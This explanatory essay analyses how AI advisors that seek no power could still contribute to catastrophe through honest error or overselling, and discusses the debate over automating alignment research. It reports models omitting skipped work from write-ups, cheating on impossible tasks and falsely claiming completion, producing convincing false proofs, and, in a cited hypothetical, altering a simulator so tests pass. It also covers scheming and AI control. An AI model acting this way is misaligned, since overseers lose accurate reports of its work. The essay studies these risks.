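# Catastrophic error from AI advisors and oracles that seek no power

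## What AI advisors and oracles are, and how a wrong answer can do harm

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives people advice, analysis or research and leaves them to decide whether to act on it. Officials, scientists and AI companies are taking more and more of their hard questions to such systems. An advisor could contribute to a catastrophe if it gives a wrong answer, nobody notices the error, and people then do something they cannot undo. This could happen without the advisor gathering power for itself or slipping out of human control, the dangers that much of the writing about AI catastrophe concerns.

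In this invented case, a laboratory designs an automatic controller for the power grids of several neighbouring countries. Before the grid operators install it, the laboratory asks an AI model whether the design is safe. The model reviews ten sets of test results and estimates the yearly chance of a region-wide collapse at less than one in a hundred thousand. Two engineers recheck some of the arithmetic, find it correct and sign the report. The operators install the controller and close their old control rooms over the next two years. Nobody has noticed that all ten sets of results came from the same simulator, so the model treated one piece of evidence as ten. The simulator also leaves out how the controllers react to one another when many lines fail within an hour. When a week of freezing storms brings the lines down together, the surge wrecks transformers that take a year or more to replace.

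The model in this story had no hidden aim and no access to the grid. It wrote a report.

### Advisors, oracles and power

An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined this arrangement as a possible route to safer AI. All oracles are advisors in the sense used here, but many advisors are not oracles. For example, a research agent that runs experiments overnight is not an oracle, because it also uses computers and changes files, but it is an advisor if the laboratory acts on its write-up.

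Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal. For example, a system would be seeking power if it copied itself to a second server so that nobody could switch it off. A power-limiting measure restricts what an AI system can itself do, reach, own or prevent, such as an isolated computer, a cap on its resources or an off switch. The grid model would have passed every inspection based on such measures because it had no power of its own to restrict.

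Scheming is a separate idea, though the two often appear together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls an AI agent scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Some narrower definitions cover only systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Even under the wider definition, a model that occasionally cheats on a test, with no hidden plan, is not a schemer.

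### Error, overselling and sabotage

A wrong answer can come about in three ways, and the person reading it often cannot tell which.

In an honest error, the system gives the best answer it has, but that answer is wrong. The grid model's miscount was an honest error.

An AI system oversells its work when it makes the work look better than it is. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes seeing this while using two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on long and difficult projects. In one project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its write-up. The skipped parts were typically the harder ones, where a failure would have been obvious. When he asked one of these models directly whether it had followed all the instructions,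 it typically admitted at once that it had not.

Greenblatt attributes this to training rather than intentional sabotage. He argues that graders who cannot easily check the work reward what looks finished, so the model learns to produce that. His evidence is personal experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much reduced within a year on tasks like his. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the result. The developers found similar behaviour in their own tests of slightly later models. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Rates in ordinary work may be far lower, since impossible tasks are a harsh test.

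An advisor that deliberately sabotages its answers is scheming, because it gives wrong answers to further an aim of its own. The danger from advisors that seek no power comes instead from honest error and overselling. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Greenblatt thinks that a stronger drive to appear successful could in time grow into something that ends in an AI takeover. But the distinction matters in practice, because a model could pass a test for hidden motives and still make just as many mistakes.

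Honest error and overselling are dangerous because either can be an undetected systematic error, a mistake that recurs in one direction and that the available reviewers do not notice. Systematic errors add up over many answers, whereas random slips tend to offset one another.

### Five links from answer to disaster

A wrong answer does no harm by itself, and a method from risk analysis helps show what else has to happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each of six large risks step by step from a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, through an event to its consequences. With biological weapons, for instance, the hazard is a model that can help someone make one, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass death. In that example a person intends the harm and the AI performs well, whereas harm from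 bad advice is unintended and comes from the AI failing at something people wanted it to do.

For bad advice the path has five links:

1. Someone poses a question. The wording already settles a good deal. The laboratory asked whether the controller was safe, and might have learned more by asking what all the tests had in common.
2. The advisor produces an answer, and the answer is wrong.
3. People accept it. Where they would have done better to reject or check the advice, this is overreliance.
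4. An institution acts. It spends the money, gives the order, or closes the control rooms.
5. The harm cannot be undone, either because it spreads faster than anyone can correct it or because people have given up the means of going back.

A disaster of this type needs every link, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. This is only partly reassuring, because the links do not vary independently. A fluent answer that looks thorough is easier to accept, and a crisis shortens the time for checking and makes institutions more likely to take steps they cannot reverse.

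People can also intervene at several points in the chain. Epistemic safeguards are rules or institutions that protect the quality of beliefs and decisions, such as independent review or a duty to state uncertainty. They mostly affect how people ask for, accept and act on answers. Chin gives little detail on how to prevent failures. For dangerous capabilities, Chin recommends capability evaluations, which the leading AI companies already carry out, but for failures the corresponding recommendation is simply to create trustworthy AI.

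### What counts as catastrophic

Chin defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risk, which threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, is a subset of catastrophic risk. The invented blackout would be catastrophic by Chin's definition only if the power stayed off long enough, over a wide enough area, to kill millions of people or bring governments down.

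Nearly all bad advice causes harm far short of catastrophe. An advisor miscalculates a tax bill or makes up a reference, and someone loses money or is embarrassed. Usually somebody finds the mistake because it conflicts with what they observe. Scientists have corrected large errors in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The belief lasted for decades but did little damage, because nothing irreplaceable depended on it.

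Bad advice can therefore lead to catastrophe when it informs a decision that has enormous reach and can't be retried. It can also do so when thousands of institutions consult the same model, or models that share training data, because they may all make the same modest mistake in the same year. Such mistakes are called correlated errors, meaning they tend to occur together because their sources share data, methods or assumptions. Chin, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", notes that minor failures in complex and tightly coupled systems can interact and end in catastrophe. In such a system, each piece of advice that contributes to the catastrophe may seem minor when people accept it.

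### Three kinds of advice

Strategic advice concerns what a government, an army or a company should do about its rivals. For example, it may cover whether a rival is preparing an attack and whether to strike, wait or negotiate. Leaders may act on the advice within hours, and it is hard to learn from because nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.

Scientific advice concerns what is true of the natural world and what is worth investigating. An experiment can often settle such questions, provided someone runs it before others build on the answer.

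Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to tell whether they do. Researchers test existing models for traits such as honesty, and infer from the results how a more capable system would behave when it could do serious harm.

When a company has to make a decision about a new AI system, alignment researchers usually produce an overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of evidence to estimate how likely the system is to be safe. If an AI advisor that seeks no power gets this assessment wrong, its error may lead the company to release a system that does seek power.

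AI systems already do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems on ten known alignment failures and compared them with 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could score every task, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

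### Calibration and verification

Calibration and verification both help people judge how far to trust an answer, and the two are easy to confuse.

An advisor is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. For example, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right, and the match should be as good at other levels of confidence. A well-calibrated advisor may still know very little, as long as its stated confidence is correspondingly low. Calibration can only be measured over a large batch of answers, and someone has to know which of them are right. Nobody could ever collect enough cases to check a figure like the grid model's "less than one in a hundred thousand".

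Verifying an answer means establishing that it is right through a check that doesn't rely on trusting the advisor. For example, if a model gives two factors of a number, anyone can multiply them. How much can be verified depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear success criteria. Fuzzy tasks don't, though some are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture shows a bus. The troublesome tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The engineers in the invented case verified the arithmetic, which was a crisp task, but the whole estimate also depended on the fuzzy question of whether ten test results counted as ten pieces of evidence.

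Asking a second copy of the same model is a weak check, because the copy may share the mistake or accept false claims in the text it is given. In Redwood Research's account, AI reviewers accepted some write-ups of achievements that had not happened, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact type of cheating.

### How much already rests on AI output

The companies that build AI are among its heaviest users. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI produced a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by the autumn of 2025 and three quarters in 2026, with human developers reviewing it. It is less clear how much this speeds up AI research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that parts of the work were becoming automatic, but that humans remained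 involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was describing AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true, because AI may contribute a great deal while a step done by humans still limits the pace.

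OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* on November 18, 2026. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. OpenAI still calls humans central to the work. Such uneven performance makes the agents difficult to supervise, because success on one task is a poor guide to success on the next.

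Outside the AI companies, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use AI every day. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial demand for ways to verify AI output, so the shortage in science is shifting from ideas to the capacity to check them.

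In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, these scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate, so AI sometimes helps choose the research question as well as answer it. On average, they asked for clarification, a check or a revision after about one request in three, and did so more often when the request called for greater expertise. They may have checked other answers in the lab or the library, which the chat records would not show.

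## Theory: how wrong advice gets accepted and becomes irreversible

Wrong advice can lead to disaster only if it gets past the people who review it. Review removes many mistakes, but if reviewers' approval also shapes what an advisor produces, the mistakes that remain will mostly be the kinds those reviewers overlook.

### Selection by approval

If a panel rejects every proposal in which it finds a fault, the only unsound proposals it accepts are those whose faults it missed. This is true whether the proposals come from people or AI, but AI advisors also go through a similar selection during training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. Mistakes that raters notice lower the rating, so the model comes to make them less often, but training does not discourage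 mistakes that raters overlook. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this selection for unnoticed mistakes is stronger in AI-generated research than in human research, so the AI's errors will concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Reviewers can reject most unsound proposals and still accept more unsound ones than sound ones. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of those, or 9. If they also accept 5% of the 90 unsound proposals, that adds 4.5 on average, and a third of the accepted proposals are unsound. If they accept 30% of the unsound proposals, that adds 27, and three quarters of the accepted proposals are unsound. The reviewers may well still feel that they are being thorough, because they have rejected 63 unsound proposals.

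In general, let s be the share of proposals that are sound, t the share of sound ones that reviewers pass, and f the share of unsound ones that they pass. Then:

share of accepted proposals that are wrong = (1 − s)f / [st + (1 − s)f]

John Ioannidis applied the same arithmetic to medicine in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), with statistical tests in place of reviewers. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports that critics have called some of the model's assumptions pessimistic. The result does depend heavily on the share of proposals that are sound to begin with. The table keeps the 90% pass rate for sound proposals and varies the other inputs.

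| Share of unsound proposals that reviewers pass | Wrong among accepted, if 10 in 100 are sound | Wrong among accepted, if 90 in 100 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 75% | 3.6% |
| 56% | 85% | 6.5% |

Some real reviewers are as lenient as those in the lower rows. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system that grades teaching videos passed 56% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an AI checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a standard set of mathematics problems. Wrong answers can also get past some AI checkers by accident. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase led one older model, Llama-3-70B, to accept wrong answers about 81% of the time on average.

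A better advisor moves its users towards the right-hand column, though perhaps not as far as they expect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose unsound proposals fall from 90 in 100 to 10 in 100, but reviewers used to good work now accept 30% of the unsound ones instead of 5%. The number of unsound proposals accepted per 100 then falls only from 4.5 to 3.

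Producing more drafts doesn't solve the problem either. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that if a model keeps trying until a checker accepts an answer, and the checker passes some wrong answers, further attempts cannot raise accuracy above a certain ceiling. In the example with the 30% pass rate, the accepted draft is wrong three times in four, however many drafts came before it. The problem is worse when the question is beyond the model, because every draft is then wrong. A reviewer with an independent 5% chance of passing each wrong draft has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

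### Evidence that approval and truth come apart

Several experiments have looked for this effect in training. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured on a shopping benchmark, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features the customer could not see. One version learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer found out how the purchase would turn out. In a test with 200 people, the two assistants received almost equal ratings right after the conversation, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people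 learned whether the product met their needs, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first assistant and 23% for the second. For the first assistant, the immediate ratings gave no useful warning because they showed no significant correlation with how well the customer had done.

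The best-known study of the effect on reviewers is less secure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that after a model was trained on human approval, people accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%, and 65.1% of its wrong answers about a long text, up from 41.0%. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later checked the study's code and reported problems with the long-text task in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training setup had cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer held enough information to settle the answer, and the automatic grader didn't see the text at all, so the model could only learn to sound right. When they used a newer model and gave both model and grader the full text, training raised accuracy from 49%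 to 72%. They reran only one of the settings and did not repeat the tests on people. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the study shows how large the effect is in ordinary training.

In both the corrected run and the shopping study, approval was a much better guide to the truth once the grader could see what the answer had to match. Selection by approval is therefore mainly a danger when the people giving approval lack that information, which is often why they asked for advice.

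### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Advice about catastrophes often comes with a very small probability attached. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what a reader should make of such a number. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument in the report is sound. The reader wants P(X), the probability of the catastrophe. The report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, because no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. The two are related as follows:

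P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

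The chance of a flaw in the report may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built on that theory, or in the calculations, and a longer argument has more places for each kind of error. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

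Beyond a certain point, stating a smaller probability should not change a reader's estimate of the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. A reader who makes the same two assumptions about flaws should still estimate the risk at one in a million.

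One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true for a moderate risk, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism either way, refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They add that further arguments can reduce the risk from flaws, as long as the arguments are independent and don't share a mistake.

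The weakest part of the calculation is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea what value to give it for the Large Hadron Collider, and the answer is proportional to it. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning behind the earlier collider's safety report after the machine had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original. The formula is more useful for showing when a reassuring estimate deserves little weight than for producing a better one.

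When reports are selected by approval, the chance of a flaw is harder to judge, because a report may have convinced its reviewers through a flaw they couldn't see. If a third of accepted reports are wrong, as with the proposals in the first example, and a flawed report still has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe from an accepted report is about one in 3,000.

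### What makes an error irreversible

Even a disastrous mistake need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that every step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own argument, including an explanation of why intervention and recovery would fail. For bad advice, four circumstances can supply part of that explanation:

- The action happens only once, so there is no smaller failure to learn from beforehand.
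- Feedback arrives late, after people have built on the answer or given up the alternatives.
- Many actors use the same model, so they make the same mistake together and nobody is left unaffected to notice it or to help.
- Time pressure forces a decision before anyone can finish checking.

### Would people notice and correct the error?

There is good reason to expect most errors to be caught anyway, because nobody tries to keep an honest error from being discovered. A scheming system might hide the evidence against it or adapt when people came close to finding out, whereas a mistaken report stays the same as evidence builds up. For example, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but his estimate left out the heat produced by radioactive decay. When physicists discovered this heat, they quickly updated their models.

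Repeated checking can filter out many errors even when each check is poor. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication raises the share of accepted findings that are true. In the example where reviewers pass 30% of unsound proposals, a second, independent panel with the same pass rates would cut the unsound share of accepted proposals from three quarters to a half, and a third panel would cut it to a quarter. The paper also cites evidence that repeated checks can expose weak findings. In a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, only six of the 166 links that had been studied at least three times replicated consistently.

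People who have paid for a plan or approved it may defend an honest error in it, so the objection that nobody will is not quite right. Ord and colleagues warn that anyone hoping for a particular result is prone to reach it. A few errors also produce evidence in their own favour, as when a forecast of hostility provokes the hostility. When advice is selected by reviewers' approval, the errors that survive are the ones those reviewers are worst at finding. Approval doesn't change the facts, so most errors still become apparent sooner or later, and the important question is whether this happens before people have done something they can't undo.

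The objection that people will notice and correct bad advice may not hold for one-off actions. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The mistake was honest, the designers were experts who knew the stakes, and the test revealed the error at once. But the test also spread fallout over part of the Marshall Islands and onto a Japanese fishing boat, where one man died. Later designers could use the correction, but it didn't help the people already exposed. The objection therefore fails for one-off actions if the first failure is large enough, though a small trial beforehand would make it much stronger.

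Late feedback more often delays correction than prevents it. Biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years before correcting the error. Such a delay becomes dangerous when people make commitments that depend on the answer before the error is found. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research is in this position, because an error may be discovered only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

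Widespread use of one model also weakens the objection. Repeated checking works in the example because each panel is independent. If the second and third panels miss the same faults as the first, three quarters of the accepted proposals are still wrong after all three have checked them. But an error that appears in a thousand places at once is easier to notice, and if the harm is spread over months, the first users to suffer from it can warn the rest. A shared error is therefore most worrying when everyone acts at about the same time.

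People check answers less well under time pressure, at least when checking takes effort. In the study by Wen and colleagues, reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a text of about 5,000 words or word fragments, and they accepted at least 41% of the wrong answers even before the disputed training. The correct answers in that dataset came from people who had no time limit. Haste alone seldom makes a mistake permanent, because people can often reverse a hurried decision the next day, so it matters most when the action is one-off.

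The objection therefore holds for the great majority of advice. It is weakest for large one-off actions, especially when institutions that rely on the same model take them at about the same time.

### Does catastrophe require competence?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, while simple or random behaviour is safe. If so, an advisor that merely makes mistakes might seem the wrong thing to worry about.

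In their model, a designer gives an agent a fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about. The objective only approximates what the designer wants. The agent knows its environment well and chooses whichever policy scores highest. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, and that what the designer values is unrelated to what the agent can attain. It then gives a minimum for the amount of information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

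information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and D is the gap between the safety threshold and the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. In a complex world p is tiny, so the designer would have to supply an impossible amount of information. A second version of the theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes with equal value, but the researchers argue that this is unlikely to make the task manageable.

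In their example, a power utility rewards a coding agent for reducing grid outages and passing simulation tests. A very capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would cause minor disruptions at most, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill.

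Random behaviour counts as safe partly by definition. Marklund and colleagues call a policy uninformed if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, and they set the threshold for catastrophe no higher than the average result of the best uninformed policy. The substantive claim is that this result is far better than what a capable agent achieves when it pursues an arbitrary goal. That is plausible when acting at random makes a robot fall over or a program do nothing useful.

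It is much less plausible for advice that reviewers have selected. Training on approval gives the model a good deal of information about the reviewers, so its advice is not uninformed in the paper's sense. The random agent is also harmless mainly because it can't get anything done, but an advisor can cause harm without acting itself. If a model mistakenly but convincingly recommends looser thresholds, the utility's own engineers will carry out the change competently, so the institution can supply the competence that a catastrophe requires.

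The theorem's warning doesn't clearly apply to this case either. Developers usually train a model and then freeze it, so it may not be maximising anything when it gives advice. Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen systems are safe. They also leave open how far continual feedback would help, which matters here because institutions revise their aims as results come in. Treating the advisor and the institution as one capable agent might bring the case closer to the theorem, but it is hard to say what fixed objective the pair would pursue. The paper therefore doesn't prove that convincing wrong advice would lead to catastrophe, or that it wouldn't.

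The result complicates one remedy for selection by approval. Liang and colleagues got better advice by having raters judge outcomes instead of first impressions, but Marklund and colleagues find objectives based on outcomes dangerous in very capable agents. The gain seems well worth having for a shopping assistant that only answers questions, but the choice is harder for an advisor skilled enough to steer a whole institution towards whatever outcome its raters reward.

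## The argument about AI-written alignment research

Many AI companies plan to automate much of their safety research, including research on how to make the next generation of AI systems safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that they might need to. If AI speeds up the development of stronger AI while safety research still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, they will probably not finish the research in time.

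A company that follows this plan uses one AI system's advice to build another, and may discover a mistake only after releasing the new system.

### Wentworth's scenario

In January 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth described in *The Case Against AI Control Research* how the plan could end in catastrophe even if the AI doing the research never schemed. In his scenario, a laboratory builds an AI system of roughly human ability and notices that the system can speed up research dramatically. The alignment team asks it how to align a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Its proposal looks fine at first glance but is wrong.

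Wentworth calls such work slop, a word that usually refers to low-quality material AI produces in bulk. The slop in this scenario is dangerous because its faults are hard to see. The team can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and it has little intuition for the problem because its past work dealt with much weaker models. The team concludes that the proposal works, and the laboratory uses it to build a far stronger system. If anyone later discovers the mistake, it is too late to correct it.

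Wentworth lists several variants. The AI may flatter the team by finding clever arguments for its favourite ideas. A researcher may ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get back arguments that satisfy the team, since these are much easier to find than a real solution. Someone may examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, although this doesn't show that its proposal would work. In other variants, the laboratory never asks for a solution, or it gets a good one and implements a crude simplification. A perfect advisor wouldn't prevent those disasters, so bad advice is only part of the danger Wentworth describes.

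Development may pass through many intermediate systems instead of jumping straight to superintelligence. Wentworth argues that the problem remains, because each system must then help to align the next. If there were ten such steps, each with an independent 5% chance of letting a fatal error through, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 40%. However, smaller steps might each be safer, and later systems might find earlier mistakes.

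Wentworth thinks most of the risk of human extinction from AI lies in failures like these, though he accepts 2–20% as a sensible range for the chance that early systems scheme successfully. He was criticizing AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems safe even if they are scheming. Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, replied that he accepted that the field has these limits. He was not persuaded that it should get less than about 20% of safety research effort, because stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seemed robustly good to him. He added that he had never justified a number in detail.

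Eight months later Wentworth wrote that the two had found their point of disagreement, which was whether scheming by early systems is likely and hard to fix, but that neither had argued it. The exchange is therefore little evidence about which danger is larger. It also doesn't require choosing between the two dangers, since Shlegeris favoured work on getting useful research out of AI systems that aren't scheming.

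### Convincing answers and correct ones

Wentworth's scenario depends on an AI being better at persuading researchers than at solving their problem. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that models were already like this. When Demski asked for the solution to a new mathematical problem, the proof often included a step that assumed what it was supposed to prove.

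Demski found this surprising because a model fluent in mathematics should find single valid steps fairly easy and a complete new proof hard. An honest failure would therefore be a series of valid steps that stops short of the conclusion. Instead, the models used an invalid step to reach the conclusion. Demski inferred that they strongly favoured convincing answers over correct ones when the two conflicted. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose false proofs fooled Demski for a while, and those from a later model, OpenAI's o1, took longer to spot.

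Those models are long out of date, and their proofs are a poor guide to what AI can now do in mathematics. The problem is also easiest to fix in mathematics because, as Demski pointed out, a user can ask for a proof that a computer can check. No such proof is available for the claim that an honesty test on today's models predicts how future models will behave.

A commenter on Demski's essay objected that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. If its ideas about safety sound good but fail, its ideas for building a stronger AI should fail too. The commenter thought the main problem was that a superintelligence is harder to build if it has to be aligned, partly because developers can use trial and error if it doesn't. The commenter also thought it made little difference whether an assistant that can't solve alignment gives a convincing wrong answer or admits that it doesn't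 know, because people would build the superintelligence anyway.

Demski replied that the two types of idea get different feedback. Researchers can quickly test whether a change makes a model more capable, and discard it if it doesn't. Long-term effects take much longer to show, so an AI could give useful advice about immediate gains and misleading advice about where they lead. Demski also conceded that the argument depends on "I don't know" being a much better answer than convincing slop. The argument would fail if the leading companies didn't care about their own AI's assessment of whether it was safe to proceed.

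The commenter is right that slop isn't what makes alignment hard, but wrongly assumes that no advice would change a company's plans. If a company would delay when told that nobody knows whether a system is safe, falsely assuring it that the system is safe would remove that delay.

### Errors in single studies

Bowkis and colleagues develop the worry in more detail. They imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N works with human researchers to align Agent N+1, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. This assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report, a collection of experiments or just one person's judgement. If the estimated probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

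The assessment needs to show low risk and be well calibrated. If the next agent will do alignment research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that agent's research well enough to assess the agent after it.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a programme that fails while everyone involved believes it has succeeded. They set aside sabotage by Agent N. They also set aside the case where the researchers find no solution and know it, because the company could then hold back.

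Such a failure can begin in a single study. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers have no such score for how a system will behave once deployed. They use substitutes such as honesty tests, and judging how much these reveal about deployed behavior is a hard-to-supervise task.

Even work that looks crisp contains such judgements. An agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test situations, interpret what the model does and decide how to present the results. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of the important judgements at first. Later, the agents would propose research directions, invent measures of alignment and write the assessments, while people acted more like a funding body reading reports from its grantees. A flaw in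 a measure an agent invented would carry over into all the research that relied on it.

Human researchers make errors of judgement too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot:

- Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Models can also recognise an author from subtle clues, so the same leak could happen in ways no reviewer would check.
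- Copies of one agent share weights, training and data, so their errors coincide more than those of separate human teams.
- Agents can produce far more research than people. This means more errors, more hurried reviewers and more room for hidden connections between studies.
- The solution for a superintelligence might rest on concepts that people can't follow, in which case they couldn't find an error at all.

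Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Experiments on shopping assistants and other tasks support the one about approval. Unfamiliar mistakes could be easier or harder to spot, and reviewers can learn to look for them, as they could with the file name. A company can limit how much research it relies on and refuse to act on an argument that none of its staff understands, although a rival's progress might make it reluctant to do either. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often any of these errors occurs in alignment research, so their paper shows a way assessments can go wrong but not how likely it is.

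### Ten studies with one flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers from Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Like the ten test results in the invented grid case, the papers may share a weakness, such as a mistaken theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate with invented numbers. Suppose that before the studies Agent N+1 is as likely to be scheming as not, so the odds of scheming are 1 to 1. A safe agent always gets a reassuring result, and a scheming agent gets one half the time. Each reassuring result therefore halves the odds of scheming. After ten independent ones:

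odds of scheming = 1 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

probability of scheming = 1/1,025 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw which makes all ten look reassuring whatever the truth. A safe agent still gets ten reassuring results for certain. A scheming agent gets them if the flaw exists, and otherwise only with great luck:

chance that a scheming agent gets ten reassuring results = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101

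odds of scheming = 0.101/1

probability of scheming = 0.101/1.101 ≈ 9%

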